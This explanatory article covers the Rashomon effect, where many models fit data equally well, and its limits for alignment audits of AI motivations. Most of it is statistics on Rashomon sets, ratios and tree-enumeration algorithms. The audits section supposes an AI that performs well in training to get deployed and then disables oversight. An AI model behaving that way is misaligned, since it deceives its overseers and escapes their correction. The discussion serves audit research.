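# The Rashomon effect and alignment audits: what many equally good models mean for certifying an AI's motivations

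## What is the Rashomon effect, and why does it matter for auditing an AI's motives?

The Rashomon effect occurs when many different models fit the same data about equally well. A model here is any rule that turns inputs into a prediction or a decision, from a five-term equation to a large neural network. The effect matters little to people who only want predictions for cases like those already seen, but it is a problem for those who also want to learn which inputs matter or, where the model is an AI system, what its behaviour is directed at.

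The statistician Leo Breiman took the name "Rashomon effect" from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon* in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), a paper better known by its subtitle, "The Two Cultures". In the film, four people give accounts of an incident that left a man dead. In Breiman's summary, they all report the same facts but tell very different stories. But in the film, the bandit, the samurai's wife and the dead samurai (who speaks through a medium) each claim to have done the killing, as *Modal reduction principles* (2024), a logic paper that uses the plot as a case study, points out. Breiman's milder version suits statistics, where different descriptions fit the same data.

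By Breiman's estimate, 98% of statisticians began by assuming that a process of a known form, such as a linear regression, had generated their data. They then estimated its coefficients and treated those as facts about the world. Breiman objected that such conclusions describe the model's mechanism, which may differ from nature's. The Rashomon effect was one of his main reasons.

His example is a regression with 30 candidate variables, from which an analyst wants the best equation that uses only five. Breiman puts the number of possible subsets at about 140,000 (the exact count is 142,506). The usual practice is to keep the subset with the smallest residual sum of squares, which is the total of the squared gaps between predicted and actual values. But many other subsets generally come within 1.0% of that minimum. Breiman wrote out three possible equations with errors that close together:

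- y = 2.1 + 3.8x₃ − 0.6x₈ + 83.2x₁₂ − 2.1x₁₇ + 3.2x₂₇
- y = −8.9 + 4.6x₅ + 0.01x₆ + 12.0x₁₅ + 17.5x₂₁ + 0.2x₂₂
- y = −76.7 + 9.3x₂ + 22.0x₇ − 13.2x₈ + 3.4x₁₁ + 7.2x₂₈

He offers the equations as an illustration and names no data set. Only x₈ appears in more than one equation. An analyst whose software returned the top equation would probably write a paper about x₁₂, which the other two omit.

Breiman had seen the same thing in practice. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree (a model that sorts cases by a sequence of questions) with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

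Breiman doubted that careful checking would weed out the wrong models, because the standard checks of fit give only a yes or a no and have little power when there are many variables. He simulated a seven-dimensional regression with a controlled amount of curvature, and the standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. Many models will pass these checks, and passing gives no reason to prefer one of them to another. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that data modellers would be unable to determine which model generated their data.

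Breiman's partial remedy was to average over many competing models, which makes predictions more stable and often improves them. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, thinks this doesn't solve the underlying problem. If several contradictory causal accounts fit the observations equally well, their average is rarely the correct account.

### The Rashomon set

Stating the effect exactly requires a few terms. A *loss* function measures how bad a model's predictions are; mean squared error is a common choice. *Training data* are the cases an algorithm uses to fit a model. *Held-out data*, or test data, are cases the analyst sets aside so that a model cannot score well on them by memorising. In an early project for the US Environmental Protection Agency, Breiman randomly split 30,000 chemical compounds into 25,000 for building a chlorine detector and 5,000 for testing it. The *model class*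 F is the collection of models being considered, such as all linear equations in five variables. The *tolerance* ε is how far a model's loss may exceed the best model's while still counting as equally good.

The Rashomon set is then

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}

where L(f) is the loss of model f and L* is the lowest loss that any model in F achieves. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, states the definition in this form, as do Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, who measure the loss on the training data.

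Other papers draw the boundary differently, which matters when comparing their figures. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) uses a relative tolerance. A tree belongs to the set if its score, which combines errors with a penalty for size, is at most (1 + ε) times a reference score. If the best score is 0.20, ε = 0.02 admits scores up to 0.22 under the additive rule but only up to 0.204 under the relative one.

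Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the set of good models relative to a reference model, because the best model in the class is generally unknown. The analyst chooses the reference model in advance, for example a flowchart that a hospital already uses to predict the severity of injuries. No reference model from the class can perform better than the best one, so their set always contains the set that the best model would define, and it may include too many models.

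*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, gives a broader definition. Two models belong to the same set only if they are close on every one of several performance measures, each with its own threshold. This definition suits language models, which developers judge on many measures.

### A worked example with two features

Take two features, x₁ and x₂, each standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.99. They could be readings from two thermometers on the same wall. A model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the best weights are (0.5, 0.5). Write d₁ and d₂ for the amounts by which some other model's weights depart from these. At the best weights the remaining error is uncorrelated with both features, so the other model's mean squared error exceeds the minimum by exactly

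d₁² + d₂² + 2 × 0.99 × d₁d₂.

Moving an amount t of weight from x₂ to x₁ gives d₁ = t and d₂ = −t, so the excess error is t² + t² − 1.98t² = 0.02t². A tolerance of 0.01 allows t² up to 0.5, so t can range from about −0.707 to 0.707, and the set stretches from weights of about (−0.21, 1.21) to about (1.21, −0.21). The model (1, 0), which gives no weight to x₂, has an excess error of 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, half the tolerance. The model (0, 1), which gives no weight to x₁, has the same excess error.

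Raising both weights together increases the excess much faster, to 3.98t², which reaches 0.01 at t ≈ 0.05. The data therefore determine the sum of the two weights quite precisely but barely constrain their difference.

A gap of 0.01 is also hard to detect. Suppose the unpredictable part of the outcome is independent noise with variance 1, so that L* = 1 and the tolerance equals the 1.0% margin in Breiman's example. On 400 held-out cases, the estimated gap between the best model and either extreme model has a standard error of about 0.01, which is as large as the gap.

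Of the two extreme models, A has weights (1.21, −0.21) and B has weights (−0.21, 1.21). Their predictions typically differ by about 0.2 on ordinary data, because x₁ and x₂ are nearly always close together. But on an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, A predicts about 1.41 and B predicts about −1.41. This input is a *separating test*, one on which two candidate models would act differently. It is also *off-distribution*, meaning that training and ordinary test data do not contain inputs like it. If the features follow a normal distribution, a gap of 2 between them is about 14 standard deviations from the mean gap, so no held-out sample of realistic size would include one.

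More data of the same kind would not narrow the range from A to B, because the calculation already uses the true error rather than an estimate. Data in which the features varied more independently would narrow it. At a correlation of 0.5, the same tolerance permits a shift of only 0.1 in either direction, between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Parikh similarly distinguishes multiplicity caused by small or noisy samples, which fades as data accumulate, from multiplicity caused by unmeasured variables, which persists however large the sample grows. Some also comes from practitioners' choices of algorithm and model class.

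### Audits and motivations

An *alignment audit* investigates whether a trained model has unwanted objectives or tendencies. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a particular country. An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, while one with white-box access can also examine its weights and internal activity.

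A *motivation* is what a model's choices are directed at, and it need not involve feelings or a conscious plan. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) treat a motivation as a description of how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, which is useful because it helps predict what the system will do. On this account, even "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket" is a motivation. Calling a system reward-seeking means predicting that it will favour actions it expects to bring high reward, not claiming that some component inside the network is structured like a desire.

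It follows that two motivations differ only if they would lead to different actions in some possible situation. Audits are useful because some of those situations may arise after deployment. *From personas to intentions* uses a more demanding notion of motivation, the latent organisation inside a model that gives rise to its aims in a particular episode, and calls for evidence from the model's internals and from deliberate interventions as well as from ordinary behaviour. The simpler, behavioural notion is enough to state the problem, but it leaves open what kind of evidence could solve it.

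If we replace Breiman's equations with AI systems, and squared error with performance in training and testing, many systems with different motivations might fall within the tolerance. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris, argues that very similar or even identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. A system that aims for long-run power has reason to perform well in training, because good performance gets it deployed, and reason to disable oversight afterwards. A system that aims to score well on the task at hand performs just as well in training but lacks that long-run aim. The post reasons from a causal model of the training process and reports no experiment, so it shows that such differences are possible but not how often they occur.

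This possibility alone limits what a good test record can prove, because good performance shows that a model is in the set but not which member it is. D'Amour writes that in machine learning generally, strong performance on data like the training data is typically necessary for a model to be useful, but often not sufficient. D'Amour also observes that the problem grew as models improved in the decade before 2021, because researchers gained accuracy by searching ever larger model classes, which turned out to contain many more ways of predicting well. One might have expected the problem to shrink, since a model that reproduces the right outputs more closely might also have to work in the right way.

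In the two-thermometer example, an auditor can easily tell the models apart by giving both the input (1, −1) and comparing their outputs. A similar test may not be possible for an AI's motivations. According to *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the most central difficulty in giving an advanced AI safe motivations is that nobody can test the result both safely and directly. Distinguishing a safe system from an unsafe one may require giving it a real opportunity to escape human control, which a developer cannot safely do.

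### The set, its members and the choice among them

Discussions of this problem easily run together three questions that need different evidence.

Which models a Rashomon set contains depends on the data, the loss, the model class and the tolerance, not on how anyone trains a model. Fisher and colleagues stress that the ranges they compute over a Rashomon set hold for any algorithm that produces models in the class. For the two thermometers, the set contains the whole range of weights around (0.5, 0.5), including A and B.

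Which of the equally good models training produces depends on the learning algorithm. Xin and colleagues note that most algorithms return a single model and leave the user no practical way to explore the alternatives. Ganesh and colleagues trace the outcome to developers' choices, some deliberate, some customary, and some arbitrary, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights. In the two-feature example, the seed can affect the outcome because gradient descent, the standard method of lowering the loss in small steps, corrects the sum of the weights 199 times as fast as it corrects their difference. A run that stops early will therefore keep much of the difference in its starting weights. So the presence of dangerous models in a set doesn't prove that training produced one, or establish how likely it is that it did.

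The loss doesn't determine whether a given model in the set is acceptable. Suppose x₂ were a stand-in for an applicant's race, and the law forbade its use. The model (1, 0) would then be acceptable and the model (0, 1) would not, although their errors are identical. Semenova and colleagues see large sets as an opportunity, because a large set is likely to include models that are fair, or simple enough for people to understand. But even if the set includes an acceptable model, the one a company has deployed may not be acceptable.

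If all the equally good models were acceptable, good performance alone would justify approval, and nobody would need to know which one training had produced. But when some are unacceptable, an auditor also needs either a test that distinguishes them from the acceptable ones, or knowledge of the model's internals or training that rules them out.

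## How large are the sets of near-equally accurate models?

A Rashomon set can contain a hundred million models and still be a tiny share of its model class. Researchers who call such sets large may mean different things, and some published figures are hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted.

### Ways of measuring size

For a finite model class, such as all decision trees up to a given depth, the simplest measure is the number of models in the Rashomon set. The weights of a linear equation can take any value, so infinitely many equations usually fall within the tolerance and counting them doesn't work. Analysts can instead treat each model's weights as the coordinates of a point and measure the volume of the region the good models fill.

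The *Rashomon ratio* compares the set with the whole class. Semenova and colleagues, who introduced it, define it as

V(R(ε)) / V(F)

where V is a count for a finite class and a volume for a continuous one. The ratio lies between 0 and 1. It is also the probability that a model drawn at random from the class belongs to the set, so researchers can estimate it by drawing models and checking how many are good enough. They have to decide what "at random" means, because the definition allows some models to carry more weight than others.

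The *pattern Rashomon ratio* is the number of prediction patterns that good models produce divided by the number that the whole model class can produce. A pattern is the full list of a model's predictions on the training cases. Because the ratio is based on patterns instead of models, models with the same list count only once.

Suppose a rule answers yes if x is greater than a threshold t, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In the four training cases, the correct answer is no at x = 0.1 and x = 0.2, and yes at x = 0.8 and x = 0.9. Every threshold from 0.2 up to, but not including, 0.8 gets all four right. At a tolerance of zero, the Rashomon set therefore contains infinitely many rules, its volume (here a length) is 0.6, and its Rashomon ratio is 60%. But the class of rules can produce only five patterns of answers on these cases, and only one of them has no errors, so the pattern ratio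 is 20%.

The pattern ratio groups models by their training predictions. This removes redundant copies, but it also groups together models that would act differently on other inputs, and an auditor needs to know about those differences. For example, thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 produce the same pattern but disagree about a new case at x = 0.5.

### The ellipsoid in linear regression

Linear regression is unusual in having an exact formula for the volume. Let X be the table of training inputs, with one row per case, and let y be the list of outcomes, or labels. A model with weights w predicts Xw, and its loss is the sum of squared errors, |Xw − y|². Write ŵ for the best weights and r = y − Xŵ for the errors that remain. At the best weights these errors are orthogonal to every feature, so Xᵀr = 0. Any other model has weights w = ŵ + d, and its loss is

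|Xw − y|² = |Xd − r|² = dᵀXᵀXd − 2dᵀXᵀr + |r|² = dᵀXᵀXd + |r|².

The last term is the lowest possible loss, so a model belongs to the Rashomon set exactly when dᵀXᵀXd ≤ ε. This inequality describes an ellipsoid centred on ŵ. The labels determine the centre and the lowest loss but do not appear in the inequality, so two data sets with the same inputs have ellipsoids of the same shape and size even if their labels are entirely different.

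The ellipsoid's half-widths are √ε/σᵢ, where σ₁ to σₚ are the singular values of X, which measure how much the inputs vary in each of p perpendicular directions. Its volume is

V = cₚ × ε^(p/2) / (σ₁ × σ₂ × … × σₚ)

where cₚ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in p dimensions. Semenova and colleagues prove this for ridge regression, which adds a penalty C|w|² to discourage large weights. The penalty replaces each σᵢ with √(σᵢ² + C).

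Again using the mean rather than the sum of squared errors, the half-widths for the two thermometers are 1 and 0.07, and the area is about 0.22. At a correlation of 0.5, the area is only 0.036. The tolerance matters much more when there are many features. With 30 features, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

The volume is independent of the labels only if the tolerance is a fixed amount. If the tolerance is a percentage of the lowest loss, like Breiman's 1.0% margin, noisier labels raise the lowest loss, which enlarges the ellipsoid. For most other kinds of model, the volume depends on the labels even when the tolerance is fixed.

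Volume also depends on the analyst's choice of units and variables. Recording the second thermometer in units a tenth the size makes its readings ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller. The area then falls to a tenth of what it was, although the predictions are the same. In an example from Semenova and colleagues, including age in both years and days makes one singular value zero and the volume infinite.

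Another weakness of the ratio is that it depends on the limits chosen for the class. The ellipse fills 1.4% of the class if both thermometer weights may range from −2 to 2, but less than 0.06% if they may range from −10 to 10.

### Counting decision trees

Xin and colleagues produced the first complete lists of the trees in Rashomon sets for sparse decision trees, using a search that rules out whole groups of trees at once. Their score penalizes a tree for each leaf, an end point where the tree gives its answer. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, an extra leaf worsens the score unless it corrects at least 1% of the cases.

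On Monk2, a small benchmark data set, they found about 10⁸ trees with that penalty and a tolerance of 10% of the best score. On the COMPAS data, which researchers use to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, they found 10¹² trees with a penalty of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%. A lower penalty and a wider tolerance can both enlarge a set, so these figures do not show that COMPAS inherently allows more good trees than Monk2. Stricter tolerances give much smaller sets. Parikh reports over 1,000 COMPAS trees within 1% of the optimum but does not state the penalty.

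The classes of possible trees are far larger than these sets. Xin and colleagues report that just ten yes-or-no features allow more than 9.3 × 10²⁰ trees of depth 4 or less. They don't give the class sizes for Monk2 or COMPAS, so a comparison is only illustrative. In a class of 9.3 × 10²⁰ trees, 10¹² trees would be about one in 930 million, and 10⁸ would be about one in 9.3 trillion.

The size of the set can be calculated exactly for a model class so flexible that it can produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers, a limiting case that Semenova and colleagues analyse. With 100 training cases there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The best pattern has no errors, so a tolerance of 0.05 admits every pattern with at most five. There are 79,375,496 of these, about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the total. With 1,000 cases and the same tolerance, there are more than 10⁸⁴ good patterns, but they make up less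 than 10⁻²¹⁴ of the total.

An auditor needs to know what share of the good models are unacceptable, and neither the count nor the ratio measures that. A tiny ratio should not reassure the auditor, because nearly all the models outside the set perform badly and a developer would never deploy them.

### The 52 data sets and the measured ratios

Semenova and colleagues examined how the set's size changes as the model class grows. For 38 classification data sets, they used decision trees of depth one to seven, with a tolerance of five percentage points of error. For 14 regression data sets, they used polynomials of degree one to eight and calculated volumes from the ridge formula.

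All 52 data sets showed all or part of the same pattern. As the class grows, the best model's loss at first falls while the ratio rises or stays about level. The loss then levels off and the ratio drops steeply, so a plot of the ratio against the loss looks like the Greek letter Γ. (For regression, the plots use volume instead of the ratio.) On easy problems, such as telling handwritten zeros from ones, even the simplest trees do well, so only the steep drop appears. On some other data sets, the researchers could not find enough good trees by sampling to plot the curve for the larger classes.

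The ratios are tiny. For trees of depth seven, Semenova and colleagues describe a ratio of about 10⁻³⁷% or 10⁻³⁸% as large, and one of 10⁻⁴⁰% or less as small.

These values depend heavily on the method. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, and a random tree in this class gets a random yes or no at each leaf. Sampling such trees directly would almost never produce a good one. The researchers instead drew 250,000 trees with random questions, set the answers at the leaves from the training data, and multiplied the share of good trees by (1/2)¹²⁸, the chance that random answers would match those answers. Even if every sampled tree were good, the estimate would be only 3 × 10⁻³⁷%. An estimate of 10⁻³⁷% therefore means that about a third of the sampled trees were good.

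The method also underestimates the ratio. If no training case reaches a leaf, the leaf's answer can change without affecting the loss, but the sampling never draws the alternative answer. Semenova and colleagues' version of the Iris flower data has 100 cases, so at least 28 of the 128 leaves are empty, and each good tree has at least 2²⁸ (about 270 million) equally good variants. The estimates are more useful for comparing data sets, as the researchers do, than as absolute sizes.

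Parikh credits a 2022 version of this study with finding ratios above 10% at strict tolerances across benchmark data sets. The measurements in the 2019 paper do not support that figure, and the ratios at depth seven are about 38 orders of magnitude smaller. The sampling method could return a ratio above 10% only for trees with a single split, because the maximum is 25% for those trees and falls to 6.25% at depth two.

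The falling ceiling also explains much of the curve's shape in the tree experiments. The ceiling drops from 25% at depth one to 0.0015% at depth four and 3 × 10⁻³⁷% at depth seven, which on a logarithmic scale is a gradual decline followed by a steep one. The lowest loss cannot rise as depth increases, because each larger class can reproduce the trees in the smaller ones. Finding the pattern in every data set is therefore less surprising than it first seems.

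In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence that the ratio falls. They used exact enumeration on 19 data sets, counting trees of increasing depth and, for linear models, patterns as the number of features grew. The ratios fell in both cases. Their explanation is that enlarging a class adds bad models much faster than good ones.

The ratio interests statisticians partly because a large one might guarantee that a simple, accurate model exists. If a simpler class were a random sample of m models from a larger class with Rashomon ratio ρ, the chance that it contains at least one good model would be 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵐ. With a ratio of 1%, a sample of 500 models would give a chance above 99%. With a ratio of 10⁻³⁷%, the same chance would require more than 10³⁹ models. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 study that real simple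 classes are not random samples. They also give a proof without this assumption, but it requires the loss to change smoothly and every good complex model to have a simple model close to it.

In their experiments, five standard learning algorithms reached similar accuracy on the data sets with the largest ratios, and the resulting models also did well on new cases. But the algorithms sometimes reached similar accuracy where the measured ratio was small, so similar scores from different methods are only a hint that the set is large.

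### What makes a set large

Parikh calls the causes that fade with more data statistical, those that persist structural, and those that come from practitioners' choices procedural.

The statistical causes are small samples and noise. With few cases, a poor model can score well by luck. A bound in the 2019 study by Semenova and colleagues shows how quickly this risk falls as the number of cases grows. It applies to a model that someone chose before seeing the data, with a loss between 0 and 1 on each case. The probability that the model's true loss exceeds its training loss by more than 0.01 is at most e^(−0.0002n), where n is the number of cases. This bound is 92% for 400 cases, which is too high to be useful, but 14% for 10,000 and 0.03% for 40,000.

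Parikh's claim that this multiplicity vanishes with infinite data holds only for models that are in the set by luck. If the tolerance ε is fixed, every model whose true loss is within ε of the best stays in the set, as in the thermometer example.

Many models can fit equally well because the loss has several separate minima of equal depth, or because information is missing, as when a study records who took a treatment but not why. Suppose half the people in a study chose the treatment, and 60% of them recovered, compared with 40% of the others. Nobody observed how the treated people would have fared without the treatment, or how the others would have fared with it. If everyone had taken it, the recovery rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 80%. If nobody had, it could have been anywhere from 20% to 70%. The average effect therefore lies somewhere between −40 and +60 percentage points,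 and more records of the same kind would not narrow that range. Parikh treats this as a Rashomon effect with a tolerance of zero, because every value in the range fits the observations equally well. Assigning the treatment at random would narrow the range.

Procedural causes include limits on the model class. An analyst who restricts a model to a few features, or a tree to a few levels, may exclude the true relationship and leave many approximations that are about equally wrong. The analyst can remove that limit, but not by collecting more data. Parikh also includes the shortcomings of training algorithms, which may stop early or end in different places on different runs. These shortcomings affect which models developers obtain, not how many the set contains.

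### How noise enlarges the set

The 2023 paper by Semenova and colleagues traces a path from noise to large ratios that runs through the analyst's decisions. They begin with labels that are wrong at random, each with probability q. If a model's error rate on clean labels is e, its error rate on noisy ones is

e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q = q + (1 − 2q)e.

With e = 0.10 and q = 0.20, the error rate rises to 0.26, and the variance of the loss on a single case rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. A higher variance makes training scores a less reliable guide to performance on new cases. When analysts see a gap between training and held-out performance, they switch to a simpler class of models, which has a larger Rashomon ratio.

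The authors prove that the variance increases, and they derive a bound on the gap between training and true loss that loosens as the variance rises. To test how the analyst would respond, they added label noise to four real data sets and chose the depth of a decision tree by its held-out performance. The best depth fell as the noise increased.

Noise can also enlarge the set even when the analyst changes nothing. The formula above implies that noise multiplies the difference between two models' true error rates by 1 − 2q. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a difference of 0.10 becomes 0.05, so a tolerance of 0.05 admits every model that a tolerance of 0.10 would admit on clean labels. The same arithmetic would apply to AI systems that developers train or test with pass-or-fail grades if the grades were wrong at random, and a worse system would be harder to tell from a better one.

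The experiments support this. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets, repeated each noise level 25 times, and listed the good trees of depth four. On average, the numbers of trees and patterns both rose with the noise. Because the class stayed the same, the ratios rose too. The good patterns also differed more from one another as noise increased on most data sets, though not on credit records or a survey about bar coupons.

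The authors say the evidence linking noise to these measures is mostly experimental. They used the plain error rate as the loss, and they warn that other losses may behave differently. Under an exponential loss, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily, a single misclassified outlier could largely determine which models are in the set.

Noise in the inputs has a different effect. In ridge regression it acts like a larger penalty C, and Semenova and colleagues prove that the Rashomon ratio then increases. They take the class to be all weights with |w|² ≤ M/C, where M is the highest loss they are willing to consider. Dividing the volume of the ellipsoid by the volume of this ball gives

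(ε/M)^(p/2) × the product of √(C/(σᵢ² + C)) over all p directions.

Every factor in the product grows with C. The ellipsoid's volume has C in its denominator, so it shrinks as C grows, but the class shrinks faster. Whether noise makes the set larger therefore depends on whether one measures volume or the ratio.

### Why neural network weights mislead

Weights can be a misleading measure of the size of a set of neural networks, because very different weights can give exactly the same function. A hidden unit computes an intermediate value and passes it to the next layer. If two hidden units in the same layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, the network's output does not change. Parikh notes that a layer of k units therefore has k! equivalent arrangements. That is about 3.6 million for 10 units and more than 10¹⁵⁷ for 100.

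Many networks also have a continuous version of this symmetry. A common type of hidden unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights and the constant that feed into the unit doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. Any positive number works in place of two, so infinitely many settings of the weights compute the same function.

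Dividing by the size of the class does not reliably correct for this, because some functions can be produced by more settings of the weights than others. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. Functions that leave units unused can therefore occupy more of the space of weights than functions that need every unit. This may influence which functions training finds, but it does not mean that the network can behave in more ways.

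Counting distinct functions would avoid the duplication, but researchers can compare large networks only on a limited set of inputs, which has the same drawback as counting patterns.

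## How can such a set be explored?

Finding one good model with an unwanted property proves that such models exist, but showing that no good model has the property is harder, because the method must account for every model in the Rashomon set, including those it never examines. Methods of exploring the set therefore differ most in what they guarantee about the models they do not return.

### Listing every member

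Xin and colleagues listed complete sets of sparse decision trees with an algorithm called TreeFARMS, short for "Trees FAst RashoMon Sets". The user supplies data with yes-or-no features, a depth limit, a penalty per leaf and a tolerance. The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. An existing optimiser, GOSDT, finds the lowest score that any tree achieves.
2. Multiplying that score by 1 + ε gives the threshold for the set.
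3. The algorithm grows trees from the top. For each unfinished tree, it calculates a lower bound on the score of every possible completion. If the bound exceeds the threshold, it discards the unfinished tree and all its completions.
4. It assembles the surviving pieces into full trees and stores each shared subtree only once.

Suppose there are 100 training cases, ten features, a depth limit of four and a penalty of 0.01 per leaf. The best tree has three leaves and makes seven errors, so its score is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. A tolerance of 10% puts the threshold at 0.11. Now take an unfinished tree that splits on feature A and ends its left branch in a leaf with six errors. The open right branch will need at least one leaf, so the final score will be at least 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. This is below the threshold, so the algorithm cannot discard the tree yet.

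Two cases with the same features but different labels can tighten the bound, because every tree gives both the same answer and gets one of them wrong. Suppose the right branch contains four such pairs. Any completion then makes at least four more errors, which raises the bound to 0.12, above the threshold. So the algorithm can skip all 2,368,522 ways to divide the right branch with nine features and three levels left. It deals separately with trees that split the left branch further.

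A search for the single best tree can discard more trees than a search for the whole set, because it only needs to keep those that might beat the best one found so far. Xin and colleagues had to switch off two of GOSDT's shortcuts because they could have removed nearly optimal trees.

Sharing subtrees saves a lot of memory. If a split has 1,000 good subtrees on each side, they can combine into as many as a million trees, but the algorithm stores only 2,000 subtrees. It can also draw trees uniformly at random from the stored structure, which helps when a set is too large to list.

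TreeFARMS produces its trees in no particular order, so a run that stops early may miss the best ones. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) introduced SORTD, which lists trees from best to worst. At each split, it keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side and combines them only as needed. If the two best left subtrees contribute 0.10 and 0.40 to the score, where lower is better, and the two best right ones contribute 0.10 and 0.32, the first three combinations score 0.20, 0.42 and 0.50. A user can stop at any point and know that no unlisted tree is better than those listed. SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS in the paper's tests, and it also handles regression trees, which predict quantities.

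A complete list contains only trees built from the splits the analyst allows. If an analyst reduces age to "over 30?" and "over 50?", the list will contain no tree that splits at 40. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presented the first exact enumeration that works directly with continuous features. Suppose that after a split at age 40, even the best way to complete the tree leaves it ten errors over the limit. Each case that changes sides when the split moves alters the number of errors by at most one. Moving the split past fewer than ten cases therefore cannot bring the tree within the limit, so the algorithm can skip those splits.

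On a bike-rental data set with 279 possible thresholds, ArborEnum's exact version took 23 minutes and SORTD took 24 hours. When Heile and colleagues used coarser sets of thresholds, they missed many good trees, some important features, and some of the cases on which good trees disagree, so a coarse set can make good models look more alike than they are. As they added thresholds, the important features usually appeared early, but the number of disputed cases took longer to settle.

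### Finding the extreme members

Sometimes an auditor needs only one fact about the set, such as the highest score that any good model gives a particular applicant. An optimiser can search directly for the model that gives that score. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, calls such approaches enumeration-free.

For linear regression, the ellipsoid of good models gives an exact formula. Let ŵ again be the best weights, and let Σ be the table of the features' variances and covariances. When the loss is mean squared error, the highest and lowest predictions in the set for an input x are

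ŵᵀx ± √(ε × xᵀΣ⁻¹x).

For the two thermometers with a correlation of 0.99, xᵀΣ⁻¹x is 200 at the input (1, −1), so a tolerance of 0.01 allows predictions from −1.41 to 1.41. At (1, 1) the term is about 1.005, and predictions range only from 0.90 to 1.10. The formula covers infinitely many models and shows that no two of them disagree more at (1, −1) than models A and B do.

Classifiers are harder to explore because the number of errors jumps as the weights change. For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues used mixed-integer programming, as Hsu and Calmon explain in *Rashomon Capacity* (2022). This technique handles problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as a 0 or 1 for whether the model misclassifies a case. It can find the largest number of predictions that would change if one good classifier replaced another. When the solver runs to completion, it also proves that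 no member of the set would change more predictions. An auditor could use such a proof to rule out a behaviour throughout the set without listing its members.

### Approximating and sampling

Some approximate methods guarantee that every model they return belongs to the set, but not that they return every member. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, PRAXIS, for decision trees. TreeFARMS discards a split only when no completion can meet the threshold. PRAXIS completes the tree with a fast rule of thumb and discards the split if that completion scores too badly. In the earlier example, if the best completion of some split scored 0.11 but the fast one scored 0.12, PRAXIS could miss a valid tree.

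The table gives run times from Heile and colleagues for trees of depth five, with a tolerance of 3%. They allowed each method 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory.

| Data set | Cases | Yes-or-no features | TreeFARMS | SORTD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 553 seconds | 683 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | did not finish | 34 hours | 35 seconds |
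| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | did not finish | did not finish | 40 minutes |

On the 22 data sets with a reported comparison to a complete list, PRAXIS recovered on average at least 98% of the trees. No exact method finished on Higgs, so its results there could not be checked this way. The evidence that PRAXIS finds nearly all the trees therefore comes from the easier problems.

Sparse additive models add up a separate contribution from each feature, such as some points for age and some for past convictions. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) cites work by Chen and colleagues that approximates these models' Rashomon sets with ellipsoids like the one for linear regression. Drawing models from an ellipsoid takes little compute, but some may fall outside the true set, so the analyst should check each model's loss.

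For neural networks, Hsu and Calmon search for extremes by *adversarial weight perturbation*. They start from a trained network and choose one case and one possible answer. They adjust the weights in small steps that raise the network's score for that answer, and stop when the loss reaches the limit. Repeating this for each possible answer gives a set of models with the largest disagreement about the case that the search can find. Hsu and Calmon prove that, by their measure of disagreement, at most c models are enough to show the full spread of scores for a case with c possible answers, so a yes-or-no decision requires no more than two.

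The proof shows that these models exist, but the search may not find them, because it takes small steps from one starting network and may miss a more extreme network elsewhere. Even so, the method found more disagreement than training 100 networks from different random seeds did. In a separate test on COMPAS, ten well-chosen networks showed most of the disagreement among 163 sampled ones.

*Dropout* is a much faster way to sample. It randomly removes parts of a trained network, or multiplies its weights by random noise, and each draw gives a new model without further training. In linear regression with uncorrelated features scaled to unit length, removing a weight wᵢ adds wᵢ² to the sum of squared errors. If each weight has a probability p of removal, the average increase is p|w|². By Markov's inequality, the probability that a draw stays in the set is at least

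1 − p|w|²/ε.

With |w|² = 1 and ε = 0.1, a removal probability of 1% keeps at least 90% of draws in the set on average. At 10%, the guaranteed share falls to zero.

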